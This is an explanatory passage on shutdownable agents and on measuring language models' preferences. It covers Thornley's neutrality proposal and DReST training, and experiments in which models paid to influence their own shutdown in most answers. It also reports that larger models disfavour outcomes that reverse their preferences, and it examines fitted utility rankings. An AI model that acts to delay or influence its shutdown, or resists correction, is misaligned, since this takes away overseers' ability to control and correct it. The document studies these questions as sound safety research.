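| | Shutdown at noon | Shutdown at six | Expected coffees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave the switch alone** | 5 coffees (90%) | 12 coffees (10%) | 5.7 |
| **Jam the switch** | 4 coffees (10%) | 11 coffees (90%) | 10.3 |

A robot that maximised the expected number of coffees would jam the switch. The neutral robot instead compares the two options separately for each shutdown time. It leaves the switch alone because doing so yields one more coffee in both columns.

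Neutrality settles a choice only when one option is at least as good for every length. With some further assumptions, including transitivity and a weak form of independence, Thornley derives a stronger condition, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its actions affect the probability of each length. You might behave the same way if you were certain that nothing you did could change your chance of dying at any moment, saving for next year but not paying for a bodyguard.

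In deployment, such an agent can rank every pair of options it will face, and the gaps in its preferences only make it disregard the timing of shutdown. The gaps appear in training, when it chooses between guaranteed lengths of time before shutdown. It still isn't an ordinary expected utility maximiser, because it ignores some of the probabilities.

### Objections to Thornley's proposal

An agent that disregards its chance of being shut down can be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If nobody shuts it down afterwards, it will make another $100. Shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it earns the money legally. Stealing yields $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let us shut it down and retrain it not to steal.

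Neutrality also has some of the weaknesses of utility indifference. A neutral agent won't spend resources to repair its shutdown switch, for the same reason that it won't spend them to break it. It may manage the news if committing itself in advance takes few resources, and it may create other agents if that helps with its work. Thornley expects copies of the agent to be neutral too, and expects people to notice most attempts to create agents of a different kind, because a neutral agent won't spend resources to hide them. His goal is more modest than that of Soares and colleagues, since he wants an agent that allows shutdown, whether or not it maintains the means of shutting it down.

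The argument also holds only if resisting shutdown would interfere with the agent's goals. A paperclip-making robot with no interest in its shutdown button might still build its factory on top of the button because that is the best site. Several separate switches would make such accidents less likely.

Thorstad argues that the proposal sacrifices too much performance. He describes a grid in which an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button that adds three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. A POST agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, no matter how many coins the long run offers. He compares the POST agent to someone who doesn't pay their taxes because they reason that they will be richer that way whether or not they go to jail.

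The drawback raised in the objection is real, because users sometimes want an agent to keep itself running. But an agent that extended its run whenever this produced more coins would also have a reason to resist a shutdown that its users wanted. The drawback is smaller if users can decide how long the agent runs, and larger if they need it to protect its own operation without supervision.

### Training agents to be neutral

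Ordinary training tends to produce agents that always choose the same length, because one length usually earns more reward. To counteract this, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward called *DReST*, which penalises an agent for repeating a length. The agent goes through a series of runs in environments that look identical to it. On run i, its reward is

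λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × s/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier runs in which it chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. Its score is s, and m is the highest possible score for that length. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short run ten times out of ten, the next short run earns at most 0.59 and a long run up to 1.69. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. It does best by choosing randomly between the lengths and then scoring as highly as it can.

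*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from small tabular agents to neural networks and language models. In April the team reported that a language model had reached nearly maximum neutrality. In an update of 7 October, they acknowledged that the order of the options partly drove some earlier language-model results. A model that favours whichever option comes first can appear to choose randomly when the order varies. The team repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason before answering.

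The neural networks collected coins on grids where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The team measured neutrality by how randomly an agent chose between lengths. An even split between two lengths scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.81 and a fixed choice 0. On new grids, ordinarily trained agents scored 0, while the DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coin value available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice may have kept the agents from relying too heavily on details of the training grids.

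Each of the four language models was trained on 2,048 written tasks. A typical task let the model choose between shutdown after 50,000 steps, with an analysis scoring 5 or 3, and shutdown after 100,000 steps, with an analysis scoring 9 or 7. On new tasks of this kind, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, and ordinary fine-tuned models scored at most 0.06. With eight answers per question, a model equally likely to choose either length would average only about 0.90. In almost all their answers, the models picked the better work for the length they chose.

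A harder test checked whether models trained on outcomes that were certain would also be neutral about lotteries. In one question, the model had a 65% chance of early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of later shutdown with a score of 9. It could spend time writing a script that would raise the chance of later shutdown to 75% but lower the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would write it, but a neutral model never would.

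| Answers that paid to influence shutdown | Before training | Ordinary training | DReST | Ordinary training, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| **Gemma 4 12B** | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| **Granite 4.2 8B** | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

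The last two columns come from a follow-up test in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points. DReST reduced the rate for every model on both tests. But on the main test, all four models still gave something up to influence shutdown in at least about two-thirds of their answers, so they were far from neutral.

Two results suggest that DReST did not simply make the models more erratic. It pushed two of them below 50% on the follow-up test, which extra randomness alone would not do. The models also stayed sensible in other choices. They influenced shutdown in 95% to 100% of their answers when doing so improved the score for at least one length and lowered it for neither, but in only 3% to 8% when it lowered the expected score as well as the score for each length.

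These experiments measure usefulness as performance given whatever length the agent has chosen, so the results don't answer Thorstad's objection about lost performance. *Towards shutdownable agents* leaves that objection to future work, along with comparing POST with other conditions to see which carries over best to new situations. The language models only answered written questions about shutdown and could not delay a real shutdown.

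## Measuring the preferences of language models

A language model, a program trained to continue text, can answer the questionnaire from the earlier sections directly, because the outcomes and the answers are both text. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave such a questionnaire to 23 models in *Utility Engineering*. They concluded that large models have coherent preferences that a utility function can represent, and that these preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. Several studies from 2026 dispute this, partly because they test coherence differently.

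### From answers to a utility scale

The questionnaire covers 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question presents two of them, labelled A and B, as observations about the state of the world, and asks which implied state the model would prefer. The model is told to reply only with "A" or "B", a forced choice that excludes "neither".

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may give different answers to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask about each pair of outcomes 20 times, ten in each order. If the model picks outcome x in 16 of the 20 answers, they record a choice rate of 80% for x.

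They ask about only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs. They start with random pairs, in which each outcome appears twice, and fit provisional utilities to the answers. They then add pairs in batches of at most 500, favouring outcomes with similar provisional utilities and few comparisons so far, and refit the utilities after each batch. This lets them skip pairs whose answers seem predictable. They test the final utilities on random pairs left out of the fitting, to guard against imposing a ranking that isn't there.

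The utilities come from a *random utility model*, in which each outcome has a hidden score plus noise, and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher total on that occasion. Mazeika and colleagues use a version named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the noise follows a normal distribution. Each outcome x has a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

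P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose A and B from the coffee errand have means of 1.0 and 0.4 and standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. The denominator is then 0.5, and the model should choose A with probability Φ(1.2), or about 88%. The fitting procedure adjusts all 1,000 means and deviations until the predicted rates are as close as possible to the observed ones.

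### How closely one ranking fits

The utilities fitted to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, predicted its more frequent answer in 92.0% of the held-out pairs. Utilities fitted to a program that answered at random did so in 50.3%. GPT-4o was also fairly decisive, giving its more frequent answer 90.3% of the time on average. The random program averaged 58.7% because one answer usually comes out ahead by chance in 20 tries.

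Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles among randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. They report that the rate of cycles falls below 1% in the largest models. For GPT-4o they give a logarithm of −1.61, which would mean a rate of about 2.5% if the base is 10, as in their plot. Both rates are far below the 25% we would expect if a coin toss decided each pair.

These results rule out random answering, but they don't require a very detailed ranking. Suppose an agent sorted the 500 outcomes into six grades of equal size, always preferred the higher grade, and chose at random within a grade. Two random outcomes would share a grade about one time in six, and a fitted utility function would predict half of those choices correctly by luck, for an overall accuracy of about 91.7%. A cycle could occur only if all three outcomes shared a grade, so the rate would be 1/36 × 1/4, or about 0.7%. This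 agent would match GPT-4o's accuracy without having a preference in most close comparisons.

GPT-4o's ranking is probably finer than that in places, since its utilities rise smoothly with quantity when outcomes differ only in quantity. The ranking was also stable under many superficial changes to the questions. Mazeika and colleagues translated them into seven languages, added typos, reworded them, replaced the labels A and B, and put them after long software-engineering logs. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities remained strongly correlated across these changes.

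A less obvious problem is that the scale of the fitted utilities comes from random variation in the model's choices. Suppose all outcomes have the same standard deviation, and a model picks A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. The fit will put B halfway between A and C. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, B is halfway only if the agent is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. An agent could easily satisfy one condition and not the other. If the agent never varied its answers, the choice rates would show only the order of its preferences.

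Mazeika and colleagues test whether models value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. They include lotteries among the outcomes, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and fit a utility to each from the model's choices. The mean difference between the fitted utility and the average shrinks as models score higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a correlation of −87%. The trend is weaker (−68%) when the model has to estimate the probabilities itself, as with a future election. The fitted utilities of more capable models therefore tend to predict choices about gambles better, though some error remains.

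### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed kind of result from this method concerns how a model values different people. To calculate an *exchange rate*, Mazeika and colleagues ask about different quantities of each good, such as lives in a given country, and fit a curve to the utilities:

U(N units of X) = a · ln N + b

The curve a ln N + b gives the utility of N units of a good, where a and b can differ for each good. Two goods can then be compared by finding the quantities at which they have the same utility. Suppose the curves for lives in two countries both have a = 0.5, but b is 1.15 higher for the first. Multiplying the number of lives by ten adds 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ 1.15 to the utility, so ten lives in the second country have the same utility as one in the first.

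Measured this way, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to small errors. In the example above, lowering the gap in b by 0.2 reduces the rate from ten to about 6.7, and raising it by 0.2 increases the rate to about 15. If the slopes differ, the rate also changes with the quantity being traded. With slopes of 0.5 and 0.4 and the same gap in b, one life in the first country is worth about 18 in the second, but 100 lives are worth about 5,600, or 56 each. Mazeika and colleagues leave out goods whose utilities fit the curve badly, which removes some unreliable rates, but curves that fit well can still have different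 slopes.

The outcomes are also described briefly, so the utilities depend on what the model assumes about the missing details. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't specify a common starting point. A model that already believes cancer has been cured may place little value on learning that it has been. They caution that utilities from different models are therefore not perfectly comparable, although they found little distortion in practice. A similar problem could affect comparisons within one model. If the model assumes that people saved in one country will live longer or were in greater danger, the exchange rate between lives in different countries will partly reflect those beliefs.

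Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar rankings, which they tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. When they added outcomes in which the model's own preference between two things would later be reversed, larger models tended to rank those outcomes lower if the preference was strong. This is relevant to the incentive to resist correction, but the models were only stating preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that the models actively resist changes.

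Training can alter the rankings. The team simulated an assembly of American citizens by having one language model answer for people with profiles drawn from census data, then trained another, a small Llama model, to match the assembly's votes. The Llama model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### What a 50% choice rate can hide

When a model picks x in half of its answers and y in the other half, the Thurstonian fit gives them about the same mean utility. At least three kinds of behaviour lead to this result:

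| | Picks x when x is option A | Picks x when x is option B | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Values both equally and picks at random** | about 5 of 10 | about 5 of 10 | 50% |
| **Always answers "A"** | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| **Switches between two strong, opposed rankings** | about 5 of 10 | about 5 of 10 | 50% |

A preferential gap could produce any of these rows, depending on how the model chooses when it has no preference.

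The second row is common in practice. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite between two outcomes, it often answered "A" in both orders, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use such answers to express indifference. In their example, GPT-4o always chooses a car over $1,000 and always chooses $10,000 over the car, but with $3,000 on offer it answers "A" in both orders. Across many models, averaging over the two orders also makes the fitted utilities more accurate on new pairs.

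The example shows that GPT-4o's answers depend on the amounts, but it doesn't establish indifference at $3,000. An indifferent agent should take the money once the offer rises to $3,001, but Mazeika and colleagues more than tripled the offer, which is too large an increase to test this. GPT-4o might instead add a fixed bonus to the utility of whichever outcome is listed first. It would then answer "A" in both orders whenever the two utilities differ by less than the bonus, even if it slightly prefers one outcome. Averaging would also improve the fit in this case, because it removes the bonus. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could raise the offer in small steps and record where the answers change. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,500 and $4,000, it would resemble an agent with a threshold or a preferential gap.

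We need a different test to distinguish the first row of the table from the third, because the order of the options affects neither. A small improvement to x should lead an agent that values both options equally to choose x, but it would have little effect on a model that strongly prefers x in half its answers and y in the other half. Another test is to ask several related questions in one conversation. If the model is following one of two rankings, its answers should all fit the same ranking, although they might also agree because the model is staying consistent with what it has just written.

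### Strengthening one feature at a time

A good fit to a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by changing the outcomes. They took statements from the earlier questionnaire and had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each, from worst to best, varying a single feature. For example, a recession might become steadily milder. They called each series a *ladder*. People reviewed the versions and GPT-5.5 checked whether the order was clear, which left 100 ladders.

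The model then chooses between each version and each of 30 fixed statements on other subjects, with 20 trials per pairing. If a model prefers a moderate recession to some other outcome, it should also prefer a mild recession to that outcome. So as the ladder statement improves, the model should choose it at least as often. Ajayi and colleagues call a series of seven rates *strictly monotone* if it never falls, even if some of the rates are equal. With 100 ladders and 30 comparisons per ladder, each model produces 3,000 series.

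On average, 59.5% of the series passed. The best model reached 80.1%. The scores depended heavily on whether the model reasoned in writing before it answered:

| Series that passed | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| **GLM-4.5 Hybrid** | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| **Nemotron-3-Super** | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 41.3% | 58.6% |
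| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 25.3% | 58.2% |

When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. They also tended to choose better versions more often over the other statements. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the feature, but that their responses don't form a fully ordered set of preferences.

The strength of this conclusion depends on how often an agent with a single ranking and some noise would fail. Ajayi and colleagues give the rates 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% as an example of a series that passes. Suppose these are an agent's true probabilities and it answers 20 times, independently, at each step. The observed rates would be in the right order only about 40% of the time, so the agent would fail most of its tests even though its true probabilities are in order.

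This kind of noise probably matters less in the actual experiment, because Ajayi and colleagues set the models' *temperature*, which controls the randomness of their word choices, to zero. Most of the resulting rates were close to 0% or 100%. So we can consider a simpler agent that should reject the first three versions and choose the last four, but gives the wrong answer at each step with probability 10%. Its series passes 59.8% of the time, almost exactly the average in the experiment.

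However, noise around a single ranking should cause the most mistakes when the two outcomes are close in value. Suppose the agent errs only at the third and fourth versions, 35% of the time at each. It still makes the same number of mistakes on average, but it passes 88% of the time, because a single mistake there only moves the point at which it switches. Noise can therefore explain a score near 60% if rates vary from trial to trial or if mistakes are common even in easy comparisons, but it is a less convincing explanation if mistakes are confined to close comparisons.

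Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise doesn't explain the failures, because they cluster in certain subjects. Among models that reasoned, 89% of series about life and species passed, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. This argument seems weak, because noise causes more failures wherever the seven versions are closer in value. The percentages also come from only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

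A high score can be misleading too. A model that always answered "A" would choose every version exactly half the time, so all of its series would pass. Opus 4.6 had the best score, but its choice rates rose very little from the worst version to the best, so some of its series may have passed because the rates barely changed.

### One noisy ranking or several

A model may have several rankings and use different ones on different occasions. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were matters of judgement (which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should hit), and two were factual (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life).

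The first test was whether a single ranking with noise could explain the answers. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, the choice rates must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. This means that if x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, x must beat z at a rate no lower than the higher of those two rates. For instance, if x beats y 70% of the time and y beats z 60% of the time, x must beat z at least 70% of the time.

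In nearly every case, the models violated this condition by more than sampling error could explain. When Chawla and colleagues repeated the test with the wording and option order held fixed, they rejected the hypothesis of a single ranking for every combination of model and task.

They describe the condition as one that all random utility models satisfy, including Thurstone's. That is too broad, because the version in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own standard deviation. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 10, 0 and 0:

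- x beats y with probability Φ(0.1), or 54%.
- y always beats z, since their scores never vary.
- x beats z with probability Φ(0.2), or 58%.

Strong stochastic transitivity would require the model to choose x over z every time. So a single Thurstonian ranking can violate the condition if the utility of x varies much more than the utilities of the other options.

Even with unequal standard deviations, a Thurstonian model can't produce a cycle of majority choices, because x beats y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean. Yet the study includes an example of such a cycle. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Unless the cycle is an accident of sampling, no Thurstonian model can reproduce these preferences.

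A model that switches between several rankings can make majority choices that form a cycle, even though no single ranking contains one. Suppose a model follows each of the three rankings of x, y and z from the earlier example of majority voting a third of the time. It will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x two-thirds of the time each.

Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of this kind. Ranking k has a weight πₖ and gives item i a score θᵢₖ. The model chooses i over j with probability

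P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ)) ]

where αₖ is the chance that it ignores the scores and picks at random. They allow up to five rankings and hold back some pairs to check the predictions. In most cases, the mixture predicted these pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

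The number of rankings needed to fit the answers varied greatly. On the moral dilemmas, the fit needed only one ranking for Google's Gemma 4 31B, 2.57 for human participants and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, counting rankings by weight. The DeepSeek figure is close to the limit of five, and Chawla and colleagues found their method less reliable with five rankings when they tested it on artificial data. The fit for Gemma 4 also needed only one ranking on both factual tasks, although the model had failed the test of strong stochastic transitivity there too. Failing that test is therefore not enough to show that a model has several rankings.

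Several rankings do not necessarily reflect several sets of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight, seemingly because it was confused about Denver. A model could be similarly confused about a policy's consequences, and its answers might then look like a conflict of values. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise shared between items could look like a mixture of rankings, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they infer.

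### Moral rankings that change with the order

A mixture of rankings also limits how often a model can choose each option. If 95% of the rankings put x above y and 95% put y above z, at least 90% must put x above z. If a model chooses x over y and y over z 95% of the time, but x over z only 60% of the time, its majority choices are transitive, but no mixture of rankings can produce those frequencies.

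In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied both standards. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness, at six levels of severity. They read off the probability that the model gave to each answer instead of sampling answers. They analysed the two orders of presentation separately, which made 60 sets of choices.

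In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking. This is far better than chance, since coin tosses would give a consistent ranking of seven items about once in 400 attempts. But only eight sets had a ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time in every pair, and only 13 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. A Thurstonian model is a special case of such a mixture, so at most 13 sets could have fitted one exactly. These figures are hard to compare with the predictive gains that Chawla and colleagues found, because a mixture can predict better than a single ranking and still fail an exact test.

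The order of presentation was the more serious problem. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or its violations of transitivity. In one set, xAI's Grok ranked violations of one principle worst of the seven, but second from the bottom when the order was reversed.

This instability disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choice rates over all levels of severity and both orders. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, and the averages also fitted a mixture. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 separate sets had. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set.

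This is a reason for caution about *Utility Engineering*, which also averages over the two orders. If a model chooses x 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, the average is 60%, which the fit represents as a mild preference for x. The high accuracy on new pairs shows that the averages have real structure, but not that the model follows the average ranking whenever it answers a question.

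### Testing the axioms

Other studies test the conditions for a utility function one at a time. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a language model's choice of a single word always fits a random utility model. The language model gives each possible next word, or part of a word, a score u and picks with probabilities proportional to e^(u/τ), where τ is the temperature. A random utility model produces the same probabilities by adding Gumbel noise with scale τ to each score and picking the highest total. If "A" scores 2 points more than "B", the language model picks "A" over "B" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5.

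The software gives scores to the words "A" and "B" in one particular question, and it does so even if the answers are nonsense. Whether the model has a utility for the outcomes depends on whether those scores are consistent across questions, which the axioms test.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive and responded smoothly to gradual changes in return and risk. The models did worst on two other tests. Moving an investment to a different position could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third investment that was plainly worse than another could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These effects mainly altered the strength of preferences, so they changed the model's choice only when two options were close.

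These models probably looked more consistent than those in the moral study partly because the task was easier. With two numbers for each option, a model can make transitive choices by applying a simple formula, much as people choosing travel packages could be consistent by looking only at the price. Ranking a betrayal against an act of cruelty is harder because there is no common unit for comparing them.

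*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models against the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that they complied more often when they reasoned before answering. Without other instructions, the reasoning models tended to maximise expected winnings. That satisfies the axioms, but a model may do it because it treats the question as an arithmetic problem with a correct answer. The tendency was also easy to override, since a model prompted to show mild fear never chose to gamble.

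Reasoning often helped in the ladder experiment too, though it lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The evidence that larger models are more coherent is less consistent. *Utility Engineering*, first released in February 2025, tested models from 2024 or earlier. Ajayi and colleagues tested newer models and found that GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full-sized GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. They suggest that training a small model to imitate a larger one may make its preferences more orderly, but they did not test this. The most recent closed models they compared were GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, whose developers have since released more capable ones.

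## Whether a fitted ranking is a preference the agent has

A utility function can predict nearly all of a language model's answers to forced-choice questions, but that doesn't settle whether the model prefers the outcomes the function ranks highest. If an actor answered the same questions in the role of Lady Macbeth, a utility function might fit the answers very well, but we would learn much more from it about Lady Macbeth than about the actor. Whether the models in the previous section have the preferences researchers fitted to their answers depends on what a preference is, and philosophers disagree about that.

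### Three accounts of preference

On the *revealed preference* view, to prefer A to B is to be disposed to choose A over B. The careful robot and the vandal robot seem to refute this, since both go left although they want opposite things. Johanna Thoma answers objections of this kind in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She grants that we need to know something about an agent's beliefs to describe its options. When both robots go left, the careful robot is choosing A and the vandal is choosing B. But once we have described the options correctly, we can still define a preference as a disposition to choose among them, without any claim about what produces the choice.

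The most serious objection is that a preference explains very little if it is only a fitted ranking. If preferring A just means being disposed to choose A, then saying that an agent chose A because it prefers A is like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it tends to cause sleep. A defender can reply that economists mainly want to predict choices, and that a ranking inferred from some choices can predict others. On this view, the relevant evidence is what the agent chooses across many situations, including ones where its choice has consequences.

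In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett uses behaviour as a whole to judge whether something has beliefs and desires. To take the intentional stance towards a robot is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that if these predictions are reliable over a wide range of behaviour, the robot has those beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. On this view, a fitted ranking would count as a preference if attributing it to the model improved our predictions of what the model does in general, beyond its answers to the questionnaire.

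In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that poses a problem for the view that behaviour alone determines whether an agent has preferences. The machine stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. We could interpret its replies as those of someone who loves coffee and hates broken vases, but nothing in the machine weighs one against the other. The table would need far too many entries for anyone to build, so the example may not matter for real systems. Still, many people conclude from it that whether an agent has preferences depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

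Daniel Hausman takes that position in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). For him, a preference is a "total subjective comparative evaluation", a mental ranking of alternatives that takes into account everything the agent considers relevant. This ranking and the agent's beliefs together cause its choices. To show that a robot has such a preference, we would need evidence that it has an internal state that ranks outcomes and that changing this state changes what the robot does.

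Hausman's view may demand too much by requiring an inner state that ranks the options. We confidently attribute preferences to each other while knowing almost nothing about what happens in anyone's brain. If neuroscientists found that no single state ranks drinks, and that many loosely connected processes produce our choices, few of us would conclude that nobody prefers coffee to tea. A defender of Hausman's view can reply that the ranking could be spread over many processes, as long as they jointly compare the drinks and guide the choice. But the more loosely we interpret "inner state", the closer the view comes to Dennett's.

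### Why a good fit does not identify a cause

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a *representation theorem*, which proves that if preferences satisfy certain axioms, some utility function represents them. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011) that we cannot use such theorems to determine an agent's utilities and degrees of belief. We may be able to represent an agent as maximising expected utility even if it does not have the utilities in the representation, or if they do not produce its choices.

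Two versions of the coffee-first robot illustrate this. One averages the utilities 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 for A, B, C and D, weighted by their probabilities. The other uses the values 10, 5.01, 2.51 and 1, which are 10 raised to the power of each of those utilities. Instead of averaging, it raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. The fast route gives A or B with probability 0.5 each, so it scores

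10^0.5 × 5.01^0.5 ≈ 7.08,

which is 10^0.85, and the careful route scores 10^0.82, or about 6.61. The second robot always makes the same choices as the first, because 10^x increases with x. A third robot could copy those choices from a list. All three satisfy the axioms, and the theorem gives them the same utility function up to scale and shift, though only the first computes an expected utility.

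On the revealed preference view, the three robots have the same preferences even though their mechanisms differ. Hausman's view requires more information. The first two robots both rank outcomes internally, in different ways, but the third may not rank anything. Similarly, the random utility models in the previous section can predict a language model's answers even if the language model never computes a noisy score for each outcome.

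### Promising models what they rank highly

If a ranking guides a model's actions, we might expect the model to work harder for an outcome near the top than for one near the bottom. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted rankings for each model in four subjects. Three concerned saving the lives of people of different religions, people from different countries, and animals of different species, and the fourth concerned political policies. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Within a group, the models almost always ranked saving more lives above saving fewer.

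The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described the task as a competition and promised that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as a project to save 60 giant pandas. In each pair of prompts, one promised an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see the promises, judged which text was better.

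Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check whether the models could write better or worse on these tasks and whether the judges would notice the difference.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First text won |
|---|---|---|
| **Promises a high-ranked outcome** | Promises a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| **Tells the model to try very hard** | Does not | 76.8% |
| **Calls the model "world-class" at the task** | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
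| **Promises a harmful outcome** | Promises no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the high-ranked outcome. These percentages exclude ties, which made up more than half of the comparisons in that row. A small effect is still possible, but it would be much smaller than the effect of telling the model to try hard.

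### Why the promise might have failed

One explanation is that the models were already doing their best. Let d be the amount by which extra work raises the chance of winning, v the value of the promised outcome compared with nothing, and c the cost of the extra work. An agent that maximises expected utility works harder if

d × v > c.

Suppose d is 0.1, and v is 0.8 for the high-ranked outcome and 0.1 for the low-ranked one. If c is 0.02, the agent works harder only for the high-ranked outcome. If c is 0.005, it works equally hard for both, and the judges would see no difference even though it cares much more about the high-ranked one. The second case might seem more likely for a language model, which has no obvious reason to mind the effort of writing a better essay.

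The models had room to improve, since telling them to try hard produced texts that beat those from an ordinary prompt, which promised money for a children's hospital. Promising outcomes they ranked highly did not bring about that improvement. When Zhou and Ackerman compared texts written for high-ranked outcomes with texts from the same ordinary prompt, the former won only 48.6% of the time. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

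The models may also not have believed the promise. A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, suggested that a model can probably tell the scenario is fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes presented in the same kind of prompt did affect the writing, and that when the models reasoned in writing, they took the scenario at face value much more often than they expressed suspicion. In a separate test on the essay task, letting the models reason first did not make the promises more effective.

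The reply about harmful outcomes is only partly convincing. The models wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful, such as funding for research on bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. This implies that they took the outcome into account, but developers train models to avoid helping with such things, and a model could react to the topic without believing that anyone would fund the research. The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence, although it may leave out some of what influences their answers.

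A third possibility is that a model writes at its usual level unless the user asks for something different. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the topic, which may have encouraged them to ignore the sponsor. Similarly, a professional translator might work to her usual standard whichever charity her client supports, and we would not conclude that she doesn't care about charities. We would be more surprised if she believed a better translation would save 1,000 lives and still didn't try harder. If the models believed the promise, their fitted rankings lack one of the main effects that preferences have in people.

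The one exception was the tenth of comparisons with the largest differences in fitted utility, where the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time. According to the post, this advantage came entirely from the policies, and seems to reflect worse writing for those the models ranked lowest, such as a national ban on abortion. Promising a favoured policy produced no better writing than promising nothing. The models may therefore have learned to hold back when a task would serve something they reject, but not to do more when it would serve something they favour.

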